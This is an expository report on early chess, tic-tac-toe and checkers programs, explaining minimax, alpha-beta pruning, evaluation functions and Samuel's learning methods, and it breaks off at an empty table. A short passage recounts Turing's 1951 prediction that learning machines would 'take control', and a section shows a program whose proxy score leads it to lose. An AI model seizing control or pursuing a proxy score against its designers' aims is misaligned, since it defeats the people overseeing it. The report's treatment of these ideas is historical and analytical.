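# Early chess and tic-tac-toe programs, later game-playing AI, and the safety questions they raised

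## How a machine can play a board game

Programs that play board games are among the oldest work in artificial intelligence. In the late 1940s the British mathematician Alan Turing and the American engineer Claude Shannon began to describe how a digital computer might play chess, and over the following decade researchers had machines playing tic-tac-toe, checkers and chess. Most of these researchers cared less about the games than about what a machine's success would show. *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?* (Ensmenger, 2011) describes how people had long taken skill at chess as a sign of general intelligence. A chess-playing machine therefore seemed to bear on whether machines could think.

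The same programs started an argument about control. By 1960 a checkers program had learned to beat its author, and the mathematician Norbert Wiener took this as a warning that people might lose control of machines that learn. Since then game programs have moved from following rules that people wrote to learning from the results of play, and the worries have changed with the methods. Nearly all of these methods rely on a small set of ideas from the 1940s and 1950s, and tic-tac-toe is complex enough to illustrate most of them.

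### The game tree

In tic-tac-toe, the first player, X, can mark any of nine squares. O then has eight to choose from, X has seven, and so on until someone completes a line of three or the board is full. A game tree is a diagram of all the possible sequences of moves. It has the starting position at the top, a branch for every legal move, and a finished game at the end of every path.

A ply is one move by one player, so a search of four plies looks two moves ahead for each side. In *A Review of Game-Tree Pruning*, Marsland (1986) traced the word to Arthur Samuel, who wrote that checkers program, and guessed that it might have come from "play" or from the layers in plywood.

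A game of tic-tac-toe lasts at most nine plies, so there are at most 9 × 8 × 7 and so on down to 1, or 362,880, possible games. Many games end before the board is full, and the exact number is 255,168, according to *How to Win at Tic-Tac-Toe* by the mathematician Norman Do. Different games often pass through the same positions in a different order, so there are only 5,478 legal positions. A modern computer can go through all of these in moments and find that the game is a draw if both sides play well, as most children learn by experience.

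### Minimax, with one position worked in full

To choose a move from the tree, a program must compare its branches. A win for X counts as +1, a draw as 0 and a win for O as −1, so X tries to reach the highest number and O the lowest. The program starts from the finished games and works backwards. It gives each earlier position the highest value among the positions reachable in one move if it is X's turn, or the lowest if it is O's. The resulting rule, called minimax, is to choose the move whose worst outcome, against the opponent's best replies, is best.

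Number the squares 1 to 9 by rows. X holds 1, 3 and 8, O holds 2, 4 and 5, and X is to move:

```
 X | O | X
---+---+---
 O | O | 6
---+---+---
 7 | X | 9
```

This position comes from ordinary play. X opens in a corner and O takes the centre. X takes 3, threatening the top row, and O blocks at 2, threatening the middle column. X blocks at 8 and O plays 4. O now needs only square 6 to complete the middle row.

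If X plays 6, it blocks O's row and gives X two marks in the right-hand column, with 9 still open. If O then plays 7, X takes 9 and wins. If O plays 9 instead, X fills the last square and the game is a draw. O will choose the draw over the loss, so the move to 6 is worth 0.

If X plays 7 instead, O plays 6, completes the middle row and wins. O could also reply at 9, which would lead to a draw, but minimax scores a move by O's best reply, so playing 7 is worth −1.

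The move to 9 is also worth −1, because O can reply at 6 and win. The move does give X two threats, since 7 would complete the bottom row and 6 the right-hand column, and if O plays 7, X wins at 6. But O wins first by playing 6. The game can finish in only six ways from the original position, and a program that has checked all six will choose 6 and draw.

### Why chess is different

In principle, the same procedure would solve chess. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, Shannon (1950) used the result from game theory that every chess position is a forced win for White, a forced win for Black, or a draw if neither side errs. Nobody knows which is true of the opening position, because the game tree is too large to search.

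A chess player has about 35 legal moves on average, by Marsland's figure, so there are about 1.5 million lines of play over four plies and more than two trillion over eight. Shannon roughly estimated the number of complete games at 10^120. Ensmenger, who assumed somewhat longer games and more moves per turn, put it at about 10^134. He imagined every atom in the universe as a chess computer examining a million moves a second since the Big Bang. By his numbers, together they would have covered about 10^99 moves, a tiny fraction of the total. A machine also could not simply store the right move for every position, because there are about 4.8 × 10^44 legal positions, according to the computer scientist Tromp in *John's Chess Playground*.

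Some games with big trees can be played well without searching the whole tree. In Nim, where players take turns removing matches from piles, a short calculation is enough. A program writes the size of each pile in binary, one under another, and counts the ones in each column. If every count is even, the player about to move will lose against correct play. Piles of one, two and three matches, for example, give 01, 10 and 11, with two ones in each column. Shannon pointed out that a machine with such a formula plays perfectly while looking only one ply ahead. He doubted that anyone would ever find one for chess, whose rules he thought too arbitrary and complicated.

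### Scoring a position without finishing the game

A chess program therefore has to stop its search early and use an evaluation function, a formula or network that gives a position an estimated score without playing the game to its end. The crudest version for chess adds up the values of each side's pieces (queen 9, rook 5, bishop or knight 3, pawn 1) and subtracts Black's total from White's. Shannon's example formula also had small terms for weak pawns and for the number of moves open to each side, with weights he described as his own rough estimates.

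Minimax then carries these scores up the tree exactly as it carried wins and draws in tic-tac-toe. In Shannon's example, White has three possible moves and Black has three replies to each. Black's best replies hold White to +1, −7 and −6, so White should choose the move that leads to +1. That +1 is an estimate that White will be about a pawn better off two plies from now, whereas the 0 for square 6 was a proven draw.

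How accurate the estimate needs to be depends on how far ahead the program can look, and most of the early effort went into looking further. One way to do this is selective search, which examines only the moves judged promising, whereas full-width search examines every legal move to a given depth. Selective search saves a great deal of work, but it can discard the one move that mattered. Marsland called that kind of pruning "error prone and dangerous", and there is a safer way to reduce the work.

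### Alpha-beta pruning

Take a small tree in which White has three moves, A, B and C, and Black has three replies to each. The evaluation function would give the nine resulting positions these scores:

| White's move | Scores after Black's three replies | Value for White |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 3, 8 | 3 |
| B | 2, 9, 4 | 2 |
| C | 6, 1, 7 | 1 |

The program works from left to right and from top to bottom. It scores all three replies to A and finds that A guarantees White 3. The first reply to B scores 2, so Black can hold White to 2 or less after B. B therefore cannot beat A, and the program skips the other two replies. The first reply to C scores 6, so C could still beat A, but the second scores 1, and the program skips the third. It has scored six of the nine positions and chooses the same move that full minimax would have chosen.

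Alpha-beta pruning means skipping branches that cannot change the minimax choice. It is named after two numbers that the program updates as it searches. Alpha is the score that the maximizing player is already guaranteed, which was 3 once the program had finished with A. Beta is the corresponding limit for the minimizing player, and it allows similar pruning in deeper trees.

How many positions the program can skip depends on the order in which it tries the moves. If it had tried C first, then B, then A, it would have had to score all nine positions, because each move turns out better than the one before and can't be ruled out early. In the best order it needs to score only five: three for A and one each for B and C.

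Timothy Hart and Daniel Edwards, two researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave the general rule in a memo. With b moves in every position and a depth of d plies, the tree has b^d final positions. If the program always happens to try the best move first, Hart and Edwards (1961), in *The Tree Prune (TP) Algorithm*, put the number it has to score at

2b^(d/2) − 1

when d is even, with a similar expression when d is odd. For the small tree above, b is 3 and d is 2, and the formula gives 5. They credited the theorem to a colleague named Levin and, in place of a proof, sent readers to Levin for a personal demonstration by "hand waving". (Marsland gives Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore credit for the most elegant proof.) The revised version of the memo, Edwards and Hart (1963), in *The α-β Heuristic*, has a drawing of a tree with three moves per position and four plies, where 17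 of the 81 final positions are enough.

In the best case, pruning cuts the search from about b^d positions to about b^(d/2), so the same effort reaches almost twice as deep. In chess, with 35 moves per position, an eight-ply search falls from more than two trillion final positions to about three million, only twice as many as in a four-ply search without pruning. No program quite achieves this, because always trying the best move first would require already knowing the best move. In the example that Hart and Edwards worked by hand in 1961, the method still had to examine 27 of 40 positions. Programmers got closer to the best case with simple rules of thumb, such as first trying captures or a move that had just refuted another line. Good programs eventually searched trees within about 50 per cent of the smallest possible size.

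### When the score and the goal come apart

Pruning lets a program search deeper, but it does nothing to make the scores at the bottom of the tree more accurate. Tic-tac-toe shows how much can go wrong there. Suppose a designer writes a program for X that looks one ply ahead and uses a simple evaluation function: count X's open pairs, meaning lines that hold two X's and an empty square. The rule is a sensible one. An open pair is a threat to win, and a player with two of them usually does win, because the opponent can block only one. In the position from before, the count comes out like this:

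| X plays | X's open pairs | O's best reply | True result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 9 | draw |
| 7 | 1 | 6 | O wins |
| 9 | 2 | 6 | O wins |

The program plays 9 and loses. It has no bug. It chose the move with the highest count, as instructed, but its designer wanted it to win, or at least not to lose. The count is a proxy objective, a measurable goal that designers give a machine in place of what they want. Designers use a proxy when what they want is too hard to compute, and they choose one that usually goes along with it. In this position, raising the count leads to a loss, so a program that is better at raising it is more certain to lose.

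The designer can try to fix the formula. Subtracting O's open pairs from X's leaves squares 6 and 9 tied at 1, so the program might still choose the losing move. Counting O's pairs double, because O moves next, gives 1 for square 6, −1 for square 7 and 0 for square 9, so the program plays 6. But the designer chose this weight already knowing the right answer, and can't be sure it will work in other positions. Searching one ply further is more dependable, because the tree then includes O's winning reply at 6. In tic-tac-toe, a program can keep searching deeper until it reaches the end of every game, and then it needs no proxy.

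Shannon's formula for scoring chess positions relied on maxims that he said had only "a kind of statistical validity", and he thought a counterexample could probably be found to any of them. He also saw that a count of pieces means nothing in the middle of an exchange. If White has just captured Black's queen and Black is about to recapture, the formula counts White as a queen ahead until Black moves. He advised applying the formula only to quiet positions, and later programs followed this advice by extending the search through any captures still in progress.

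Even so, a program can miss a loss that comes just after the point where its search stops. Marsland gives an example in which Black is bound to lose the queen but can delay the loss by pushing pawns into the path of the attacking bishop. White takes each pawn, and after eight plies Black has lost four pawns but still has the queen. A program that stops there scores the line as if the queen were safe. Black then loses the queen anyway, and is four pawns worse off than if the program had accepted the loss at the start. Programmers call this the horizon effect, and Marsland found it in every chess program of the day.

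Such mistakes are easier to catch in board games because the rules define exactly what counts as winning. Anyone who plays the game out can see that the proxy has failed.

### Who writes the evaluation function

In all these examples a person chose what to count and how much weight to give it. A program could instead have learned to double the weight on O's pairs. It might start with an arbitrary weight, play many games and adjust the weight according to the results, until it no longer lost by ignoring O's threats. This is the simplest form of learning by reward. Some learning programs adjust only a few weights on features that people picked. Others use a neural network, a large web of simple calculations. Training sets the strengths of the connections between them, and the individual numbers may not correspond to anything a chess player would recognize. Minimax and alpha-beta pruning work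 with either kind of program, because they need only a score for each position at the bottom of the tree, however it was produced.

If people wrote the evaluation function by hand, they can read which positions it scores highly and can sometimes work out in advance where a high score won't help the machine win, as with square 9. If the machine learned the function, people know which results they rewarded, but they have to infer what it scores highly from how the machine plays or by studying its internals. Good play in every game so far does not guarantee that the function's scores will match the rewarded results in a new position.

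## The first chess and tic-tac-toe programs, 1945 to 1952

In 1945, before any stored-program computer was running, Turing predicted that computers would probably play "very good chess". Over the next seven years, a few people in Britain and North America tried to make machines play board games. Machines mastered tic-tac-toe, and one could play most of a game of checkers. No computer played a whole game of chess, and the best-known chess program of the period ran only on paper, with Turing doing the calculations by hand.

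### Two tic-tac-toe machines

Visitors to the Canadian National Exhibition in Toronto in 1950 could play tic-tac-toe against Bertie the Brain, a machine four metres tall. The engineer Josef Kates had built it to show off a small vacuum tube he had designed. A player pressed a square on a lit keypad, and the machine replied in a fraction of a second. A scoreboard above it set "computer brain" against "human brain". A careful player can always draw at tic-tac-toe, so the claim in Spacing's *Meet Bertie the Brain, the world's first arcade game, built in Toronto* that Bertie invariably won, whoever moved first, can't be quite right, though most visitors presumably made mistakes. Kates often sat beside the machine and turned the difficulty down for children and up for adults. The comedian Danny Kaye beat it in front of a *Life* photographer after Kates had lowered the setting several times.

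Bertie the Brain could only play tic-tac-toe. In 1952 Sandy Douglas, a doctoral student at Cambridge, wrote a tic-tac-toe program for EDSAC, a room-sized general-purpose computer. The program, now known as OXO, played perfectly and was part of his thesis on how people and computers interact. The player chose a square with a telephone dial and saw the board on a small screen, 35 dots by 16, that normally showed the contents of the computer's memory.

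Neither machine showed much about intelligence, because anyone patient enough can work out perfect play in tic-tac-toe by following every sequence of moves to its end. In *Chess*, Turing (1953) gave this rule and remarked that it was practical for tic-tac-toe but "of merely academic interest" in chess.

### Shannon's plan for a chess program

Shannon first presented his chess paper at a convention in New York in March 1949. He admitted that a chess program might have no practical importance, but he hoped it would open the way to machines that could route telephone calls, translate languages, make decisions in simplified military operations or orchestrate a melody. All these tasks need something like judgement, and their answers are better or worse rather than simply right or wrong. Chess was a good place to start because its rules and goal are exact.

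The paper describes a program in enough detail for someone else to write it. The program stores a number from −6 to 6 for each square to show what is on it, and separate routines list the legal moves of each kind of piece. Another routine scores positions by adding up White's points and subtracting Black's. Shannon's formula starts with the usual values of the pieces, adds 0.1 for each legal move a side has, and subtracts 0.5 for each doubled, backward or isolated pawn, which are hard to defend. A king counts 200, an artificial value large enough that no other gain can make up for checkmate.

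If White is a pawn ahead but has one isolated pawn, and Black has ten more legal moves, the formula gives 1 − 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, a slight advantage for Black. Changing the weights would change the score, and Shannon pointed out that it would also change the machine's style of play. Large penalties for weak pawns, for example, would make it play a cautious, positional game.

Shannon reached his figure of 10^120 possible games by taking about 30 legal moves as typical, so that a move by White and a reply by Black give roughly 1,000 possibilities. A game of 40 moves on each side then gives 1,000 multiplied by itself 40 times. He wrote that a machine checking one line of play every microsecond would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move. (He was being generous to the machine: his own numbers give about 10^106.)

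Shannon then calculated how long it would take to look only three moves ahead for each side. In this report's terms, that is a full-width search of six plies. He called a program that searches this way Type A. It would have to score about 1,000 × 1,000 × 1,000, or a billion, positions. At one microsecond each, a single move would take 1,000 seconds, or more than 16 minutes, and the machine's half of a 40-move game would take at least ten hours.

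Shannon called his figure of one microsecond to score a position "very optimistic". The Ferranti Mark I, installed at Manchester University in 1951, took about 1.2 milliseconds for an average instruction. Even if it could have scored a position with a single instruction, it would have spent two weeks on each move.

The machine would still play badly, because it would stop at exactly three moves even if a king was in check or an exchange was half finished. Shannon compared this with how strong players think. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot had asked chess masters to think aloud while choosing a move, and in one experiment the master considered 16 lines of play and only 44 positions in all.

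Shannon therefore argued for selective search, which he called Type B. This needed two extra functions. One checked whether a position was quiet enough to score, which it would not be if, for instance, a piece was attacking a more valuable one. The program would look at least two moves ahead and then continue until the position was quiet, up to a limit of perhaps ten moves. The other function rated how much each move deserved attention, with high ratings for checks, captures and attacks. The program would consider every first move of its own but require higher ratings as it looked further ahead, so that it followed fewer lines to a greater depth.

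Shannon warned that the second function must not throw out moves that "merely look bad at first sight", because giving up a piece is sometimes the strongest move, but he offered no way to ensure this. His case for selective search also rested on the billion positions, and he did not know about alpha-beta pruning. With 30 moves in every position and perfect move ordering, pruning would reduce the billion positions to about 54,000 and the 16 minutes to about a twentieth of a second. This is partly why full-width search later prevailed over selective search.

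### Turing's paper machine

Turing had been thinking about mechanical chess since 1941, when he was breaking codes at Bletchley Park. In the late summer of 1948 he and the economist David Champernowne worked out a system of rules for choosing moves, which became known as Turochamp. Champernowne's wife, a beginner, played against it and lost. Turing started to code the system for the Ferranti Mark I but never finished.

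Turing published a set of rules for playing chess. The machine first does a full-width search of two plies, covering each of its own moves and each reply. It then searches selectively, following only recaptures, captures of undefended pieces, captures of a more valuable piece by a less valuable one, and checkmates. It scores the position when none of these is left, which keeps it from counting pieces in the middle of an exchange.

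Turing's piece values were close to Shannon's, with 10 for a queen and 3½ for a bishop, but he divided White's total by Black's instead of subtracting. Suppose White has 20 points and Black 15. If they exchange queens, White has 10 and Black 5. The difference is still 5, but the ratio has risen from 1.33 to 2, so a machine that uses the ratio will favor exchanges when it is ahead, as good players do.

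In a quiet position, most moves neither win nor lose pieces, so a second score breaks the tie. It adds points for pieces with many available moves, defended pieces, castling and advanced pawns, and subtracts points for an exposed king. The king's exposure is the square root of the number of moves a queen would have from its square.

In 1952 Turing played a game against Alick Glennie, a colleague at Manchester, by working through these rules with pencil and paper. Each move took him at least a quarter of an hour. Turing played White and lost in 29 moves, after his queen took a pawn and Black's rook pinned the queen against the king. Turing's typescript instead ends with Black giving checkmate. Just before the mate, White gives up a rook for a pawn with check, a move Turing annotated "Heads in the sand!" The sacrifice looks like an early case of the horizon effect.

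The game is doubtful evidence of what the rules could do. In 2004 programmers at the software company ChessBase turned the rules into a working program, and its moves differed from Turing's in ten places. *Reconstructing Turing's "Paper Machine"* (Friedel and Kasparov, 2017) describes how the team spent weeks looking for its mistake. Ken Thompson, a pioneer of computer chess, wrote a separate version and found most of the same differences. Donald Michie, who had worked with Turing during the war, told the team to look for the bug in Turing, who "did not care about details".

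Turing first departed from his rules on the first move, when he pushed the king's pawn two squares instead of one. The longer push earns 0.2 more for the advanced pawn, but it gives the imaginary queen on the king's square two moves instead of one, which subtracts √2 − √1, or about 0.4. The shorter push therefore scores about 0.2 higher. Turing knew that the king was in no danger so early in the game, and he probably never did the calculation.

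Turing skipped moves he thought inferior, and these shortcuts changed which moves he chose. Alpha-beta pruning never changes the move that minimax would choose, so Friedel and Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, seem too generous in suggesting that Turing was using it before anyone had invented it. The game is better evidence of how a weak player performs with a set of rules to consult, but the rules produce recognizable chess when a computer follows them exactly. Kasparov beat the reconstruction in 16 moves in 2012, and thought that at five seconds a move it could beat most amateurs.

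Turing based the rules on how he thought he chose his own moves. He called them "a caricature of my own play" and said they led to oversights much like his. He also said they were useless in the endgame, which would need a separate system.

### What ran on a computer

Dietrich Prinz, who worked for Ferranti, the firm that made the Manchester machine, wrote the first chess program to run on a computer. In November 1951 it began solving chess problems, but only those in which White must force checkmate in two moves. It tried every move until one worked. To save time and memory, Prinz left out castling, pawn promotion and the pawn's opening double step, and the program did not distinguish checkmate from stalemate.

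On its first problem, Prinz's program tried twelve moves that failed before finding the solution, which was to move a rook to a square where a pawn could take it. A selective program might have rejected that move immediately. But the search took about fifteen minutes, much of it spent copying data between two kinds of memory and checking for errors. Prinz never used the program again.

Checkers (draughts in Britain) was more manageable. Christopher Strachey, a schoolteacher, wrote a program for it in his spare time. He first tried it in July 1951 on the Pilot ACE, a computer at the National Physical Laboratory near London, where it used up all the memory, according to History of Information's *"Game of Draughts," One of the Earliest Computer Games*. He then rewrote it for the larger Manchester machine. The laboratory's programmers were amused that the program was about 20 pages long, but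 after a couple of corrections it ran and finished by playing "God Save the King" on the loudspeaker.

By the summer of 1952 a person could play against Strachey's draughts program, which showed the board on a cathode ray tube and typed its moves on a teleprinter. If an opponent kept entering wrong information, it typed increasingly rude messages that Strachey had written, the last of which told the player to go and find a human being. According to David Link, who got the program working again on a simulated Mark I, it counted 3 for a king and 1 for an ordinary piece, and usually looked three plies ahead because looking further took too long (Computer Conservation Society, *Resurrection*, 2012).

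This simple scoring led the program to give away pieces whenever its opponent was about to get a king. The reason was probably that a new king raised the opponent's score by 2, while a lost piece counted for only 1. Checkers players must capture when they can, so the program could offer a piece to force a capture and delay the new king beyond the point where its search stopped. The threat was still there on the next turn, so the program gave up another piece for the same reason.

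Strachey kept the same values but changed the search. If either of the last two moves in a line was a capture, the program looked further before scoring the position. This resembles Shannon's advice about quiet positions and addresses the same weakness that Turing noted in his own machine's play.

Strachey wrote that the program would play a complete game at a reasonable speed. Link disputes this in an article for the Computer Conservation Society, because the code has no routine for the endgame or for detecting a win. More than half of the program dealt with tasks such as reading and printing moves, which Strachey thought typical of such work.

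### Whether playing chess is thinking

By 1952, nobody had built the skilful chess machine that the larger claims were about. Shannon had already said that people generally believe good chess requires thinking. If a machine played well, he thought, they would have to admit that mechanized thinking was possible or else "further restrict our concept of 'thinking'".

The argument is sound, but it does not establish which choice is better, and Shannon's own account of the machine gives some support to narrowing the concept. He compared it to a beginner who has learned a few principles and calculates with tremendous energy and accuracy but has no experience. A chess master recognizes thousands of familiar situations and uses them to decide what to calculate. Shannon saw no reason for a machine to copy the master. He thought designers should use the machine's speed and allow for its poor recognition.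 A machine built this way might play excellent chess, but people might learn very little from it about how humans play.

Turing separated several questions that people in this dispute tend to confuse. He was confident that a machine could play a reasonably good game of chess. He also believed, without claiming proof, that a machine could improve with experience, and that one could answer questions so well that nobody could tell its answers from a person's. He wrote that he would never know whether a machine could have feelings, just as he could never be entirely sure that another person felt what he felt. In his view, success at chess would not settle the question of feelings.

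### Can a machine outplay its designer?

A common objection to this work was that a machine does only what its designer tells it to do, and so can't play better than the designer. Turing compared this with the claim that no animal can swallow an animal heavier than itself. He wrote that both claims sound as if they must be true but, as far as he knew, are false. A machine can follow the designer's method a move further than the designer has time to.

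Shannon agreed that the designer could in principle work out every move the machine would make, but not in the time allowed for a game. Shannon (1950), in *To Beat a Computer at Chess, Prevent It from Learning*, added that a designer annoyed at losing could always change the program to make it weaker.

Speed answers the objection in one sense, but it leaves the machine with the designer's ideas about chess. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby asked in 1952 whether a mechanical chess player could outplay its designer, in an article and again at one of the Josiah Macy Jr. Foundation's conferences on cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. His answer was that it could, by random variation and selection by results. The argument runs roughly like this:

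1. If the machine has only the rules that its designer gave it, its judgement of a position is no better than the designer's.
2. A random device can alter those rules in ways that the designer did not choose and might never have thought of.
3. The machine plays games with the altered rules. It keeps the changes that lead to more wins and drops the others.
4. After enough rounds, its rules may be better than any the designer knows. The designer had to supply the test, which is winning, but did not have to know how to pass it.

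Evolution by natural selection works in much the same way, and nobody had to understand eyes for eyes to develop.

The engineers Julian Bigelow and Jerome Wiesner objected that the randomness added nothing to a systematic search. Any good rule that a random device can find is one of the possibilities open to the machine, so a machine that goes through them in order will find it too.

Shannon valued a bishop at 3 points and Turing valued it at 3½, but neither had proved his number. A machine could compare the two values by playing a long series of games between programs that differed only in this number. It could also test other values, either chosen at random or in steps such as 3.0, 3.1 and 3.2. If one of them beat both Shannon's and Turing's values, the machine would have discovered something about chess that neither man had programmed into it.

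Bigelow and Wiesner were therefore right that randomness is not essential. Random moves alone also don't produce skillful play. Shannon played a few games against a strategy of random legal moves and usually checkmated it in four or five moves.

Chance may still be useful in practice. Twenty weights with ten possible values each give 10^20 combinations, and a machine that tried them in order would spend all its time varying the last few weights. Random trials spread over the whole range. A designer could get a similar spread from a well-chosen list, so the advantage of using chance is convenience.

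The objection does not affect Ashby's main conclusion, because the systematic machine would also outplay its designer. Its advantage comes from how moves are selected. According to an editor's note to a later article by Ashby (1956), producing a set of moves is easy, and choosing the right one "is the hard part". In Ashby's scheme, the results of the games determine the choice, and they can contain information that the designer never had.

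Turing suggested much the same procedure, in which a machine might vary its piece values and keep whichever gave the best results. He wondered who should get the credit if such a machine found something new. He compared this to a defence minister ordering research into a counter to the bow and arrow, and asked whether the minister or the inventor of the shield should get the credit.

Shannon also described a higher-level program that would adjust the weights according to the results of games, but he considered the known methods impractical. His own figures suggest they would have been too slow. If each side needed ten hours for its moves, a hundred games would take nearly three months and might settle only the value of a bishop. He called the inability to learn from mistakes the machine's chief weakness. Ashby's conclusion therefore had no working example in 1952. Samuel's checkers program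 later became the first strong example.

### Turing's machine at school

Turing had gone further in a talk for BBC radio in 1951. He began by questioning the saying that you cannot make a machine to think for you. Turing (1951) said in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* that a sufficiently elaborate machine could do well on any fixed set of tests, but that repeating one kind of error would give it away. He thought a machine that learned from experience would be much more impressive, and proposed to start with a fairly simple one and educate it.

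Turing expected the machine to spend most of its time on games such as chess, Go and perhaps bridge, since it would have no hands or feet and would not need to eat. A schoolmaster with no detailed knowledge of how it worked would teach it through a typewriter. The mechanic who built it could maintain it but could take no part in the lessons. Turing wanted this separation because someone who knew the machinery could design lessons that simply built in the desired behaviour. He thought that would be cheating, almost as bad as hiding a man inside the machine.

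The machine would keep a list of everything it had said, heard and played, with indexes for finding similar situations. To make a choice, it would look up what it had done in such situations and whether the outcome had been good or bad. At first it might use a crude rule, such as choosing the action that had led to the most good outcomes. Later it might work out a better rule for itself.

This requires a way to tell the machine which outcomes are good. Turing suggested giving the schoolmaster two keys, one for pleasure and one for pain. The machine would gradually come to treat other things as desirable or undesirable if they had often accompanied one of the keys. An angry remark might become so ominous that the schoolmaster no longer needed the pain key. This is a sketch of what was later called reinforcement learning. The schoolmaster's judgement serves the same purpose as winning in a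 board game, but it is a less exact test because a schoolmaster can be mistaken about an answer.

Turing also wanted the machine to use a random tape of zeros and ones when making its choices. Its experiences would then not completely determine its behavior, and an experimenter could steer its development by secretly choosing some of the numbers.

At the end of the talk he asked his listeners to assume that such machines were possible. He said intellectuals would oppose them for fear of losing their jobs, but that this fear was probably mistaken, because people would have plenty to do trying to keep up with the machines. He thought the machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". They would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. At some stage, therefore, "we should have to expect the machines to take control", as in Samuel Butler's 1872 novel *Erewhon*.

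Turing's "therefore" leaves out part of the argument. He gave reasons why the machines might become more intelligent than people, but didn't explain why they would want control or how they would get it. He also didn't say what would happen to the schoolmaster's two keys once the machine was more intelligent than the schoolmaster.

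## Programs that learned to play: Samuel's checkers and Michie's matchboxes, 1952 to 1967

Ashby and Turing had argued that a machine could improve its play by trying changes and keeping the ones that worked, but in 1952 neither had a program that did this. Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, built one over the next few years. His checkers program was running on an IBM 701 in 1952, and he added learning in 1955 and demonstrated it on television on February 24, 1956. IBM's president, Thomas Watson, predicted that the demonstration would raise the company's share price by 15 points, and it did, according to the IEEE Computer Society's *Arthur Lee Samuel*.

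Samuel (1959), in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, reported that a computer could learn, in eight or ten hours of machine time, to play better than the person who wrote its program. The standard was low, since he later called himself "not a very good checker player". But the program had learned on its own how much weight to give each feature of a position, which is roughly what Ashby had said a machine could do.

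Samuel hoped that learning would one day spare programmers from spelling out every step of a solution. He saw two approaches. One was to train a randomly connected network, a crude imitation of a nervous system, by reward and punishment, but he thought the networks of the day were much too small for this. The other was to write a program that could learn a few specific things. Such a program would need rewriting for every new task, but he could build it right away. He chose checkers over chess because its simpler rules let him concentrate on the learning.

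### The program before it learned

Samuel's program searched at least three plies ahead, and up to 20 if a capture or an exchange was pending. It then scored the positions it had reached and chose a move by minimax, taking about 30 seconds per move.

A player wins at checkers by leaving the opponent without a legal move. The program could seldom search that far ahead, so Samuel had it compare the total value of each side's pieces instead. He counted a king as 3 and an ordinary piece as 2, partly because values of 3 and 1 had led Strachey's program to give pieces away to delay an opponent's new king. With Samuel's values, an opponent's new king lowers the program's score by 1 and losing an ordinary piece lowers it by 2, so the sacrifice no longer looks worthwhile.

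The rest of the score came from smaller features, such as how many squares a side could move to. The program multiplied each feature by a weight and added up the results.

### Learning by remembering

The simpler of Samuel's two methods was rote learning. The program stored the positions from its games with the scores its searches had given them. This saved time when a position came up again and made later searches deeper.

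Suppose the program always searches three plies and has saved a position P with the score from such a search. In a later game it starts from another position, Q, and reaches P after three plies. It then uses P's saved score, which already accounts for the three plies after P, instead of applying its formula to P. If that score decides the choice of move, Q gets a score based on six plies of play, although the program searched only three. The program then saves Q with its score, and a search that reaches Q in a future game can benefit from nine plies.

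Several early attempts failed because the program did not prefer quick wins to slow ones. With two kings against one, it could win from almost any position, so every move led to a winning score and it might never finish the game. Samuel fixed this by reducing the score slightly for each ply it passed on its way back up the tree. If a win counts 100 and the program takes off 1 for each ply, a win four plies away is worth 96 and a win ten plies away is worth 90. The program therefore chooses the quicker win, and when it is losing, the same rule makes it delay the loss.

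The program also had to delete positions, because it stored them on magnetic tape and a long tape took too long to search. Each position had an age, which went up by one about every 20 moves and fell by half whenever the program used the position. The program deleted a position once its age passed a fixed limit.

The program played against itself and many people, including several checkers masters, and played through games from books. By then it had about 53,000 positions on tape. It played the opening very well and recognized most won and lost endings many moves in advance. Its middle game had hardly improved, presumably because positions there seldom repeat. Samuel estimated that a real improvement would take at least 20 times as many positions, or more than a million. He rated the program as a better-than-average novice.

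### Learning what to count

Samuel called his second method generalization. The program used its experience to adjust its scoring formula instead of saving positions, and could then apply the formula to new positions. Samuel listed 38 features, including control of the centre, exposed pieces, and gaps in a side's formation. The program used 16 at a time and kept the rest in reserve. It selected which features to use, set how much each counted, and determined whether each was good or bad for the side that had it.

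Samuel's checkers program practised by self-play, which means training a program on games against itself or a copy. Samuel called the two players Alpha and Beta. Alpha changed its formula after every move, while Beta kept the same formula for a whole game. If Alpha won, or was ahead when the game stopped, Beta took over Alpha's formula. If Beta won, Alpha got a black mark.

To improve its formula during a game, Alpha needed a way to detect errors in its scores, but it could only check them with the same formula. Samuel solved this by comparing two scores from different moments. Alpha saved its score for the current position, made a move, and waited for its opponent's reply. It then searched ahead from the new position and brought the resulting score back up the tree. Samuel called the difference between this new score and the saved one delta.

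For example, suppose Alpha scores a position at +4, made up of +6 for mobility and −2 for exposed pieces. One move and one reply later, its search returns +9. Delta is +5, so the first score was apparently too low. Mobility, which raised the score, should have counted for more, and exposed pieces, which lowered it, should have counted for less. A negative delta would have implied the opposite.

Alpha treats the later score as the better one because it comes from looking further ahead. A crude formula does less harm at the end of a long search, since by then an advantage in mobility may have turned into an extra piece. Samuel said the aim was to make the score of the present position look like the score at the end of the most likely line of play. If the program did this perfectly, scoring a position without any search would be as good as searching to the end of the game. Programs that taught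 themselves backgammon in the 1990s built on this idea.

A single delta is weak evidence, so Alpha kept a running average for each feature. It recorded +1 when the feature's contribution had the same sign as delta and −1 when it had the opposite sign:

new average = old average + (latest result − old average) / N

N started at 16 and rose in steps to 256. A feature new to the formula began at 0, so one agreement raised it only to 1/16, whereas a plain average would have jumped to 1.

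The program set each feature's weight from its average, using powers of 2 to spread the weights widely. After 42 games in one series, the leading feature's average was 4.5 times the twelfth's (0.45 against 0.10), and its weight was more than 16,000 times as large (2^18 against 2^4).

After every move, the active feature with the lowest average got a mark against it. A feature with eight marks went to the bottom of the reserve list, and the feature at the top of that list replaced it. A replacement occurred once every eight moves on average, so a rejected feature got another chance after about 176 moves.

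### What went wrong in training

At first the weights swung back and forth because Alpha was comparing a saved score, calculated with the old weights, to a score calculated with the new weights. If Alpha had just raised a weight, the score could go up even though the position was no better, and Alpha would respond to its own correction. Samuel compared this to an electrical circuit that becomes unstable because its feedback arrives late. He fixed it by having the program recalculate the saved score whenever the weights changed.

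A harder problem was that Alpha could get stuck with a set of weights that any small change would make worse, even though a very different set would play much better. Samuel called these points secondary maxima. When Alpha had three black marks, the program treated it as stuck and cut the weight of its leading feature to zero. This change was drastic and arbitrary, and Samuel sometimes intervened by hand as well.

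He tested the method in a series of 28 games between Alpha and Beta, starting with 16 arbitrary features, all with equal weights.

| Games | Alpha's results | Changes of leading feature | Quality of play |
|---|---|---|---|
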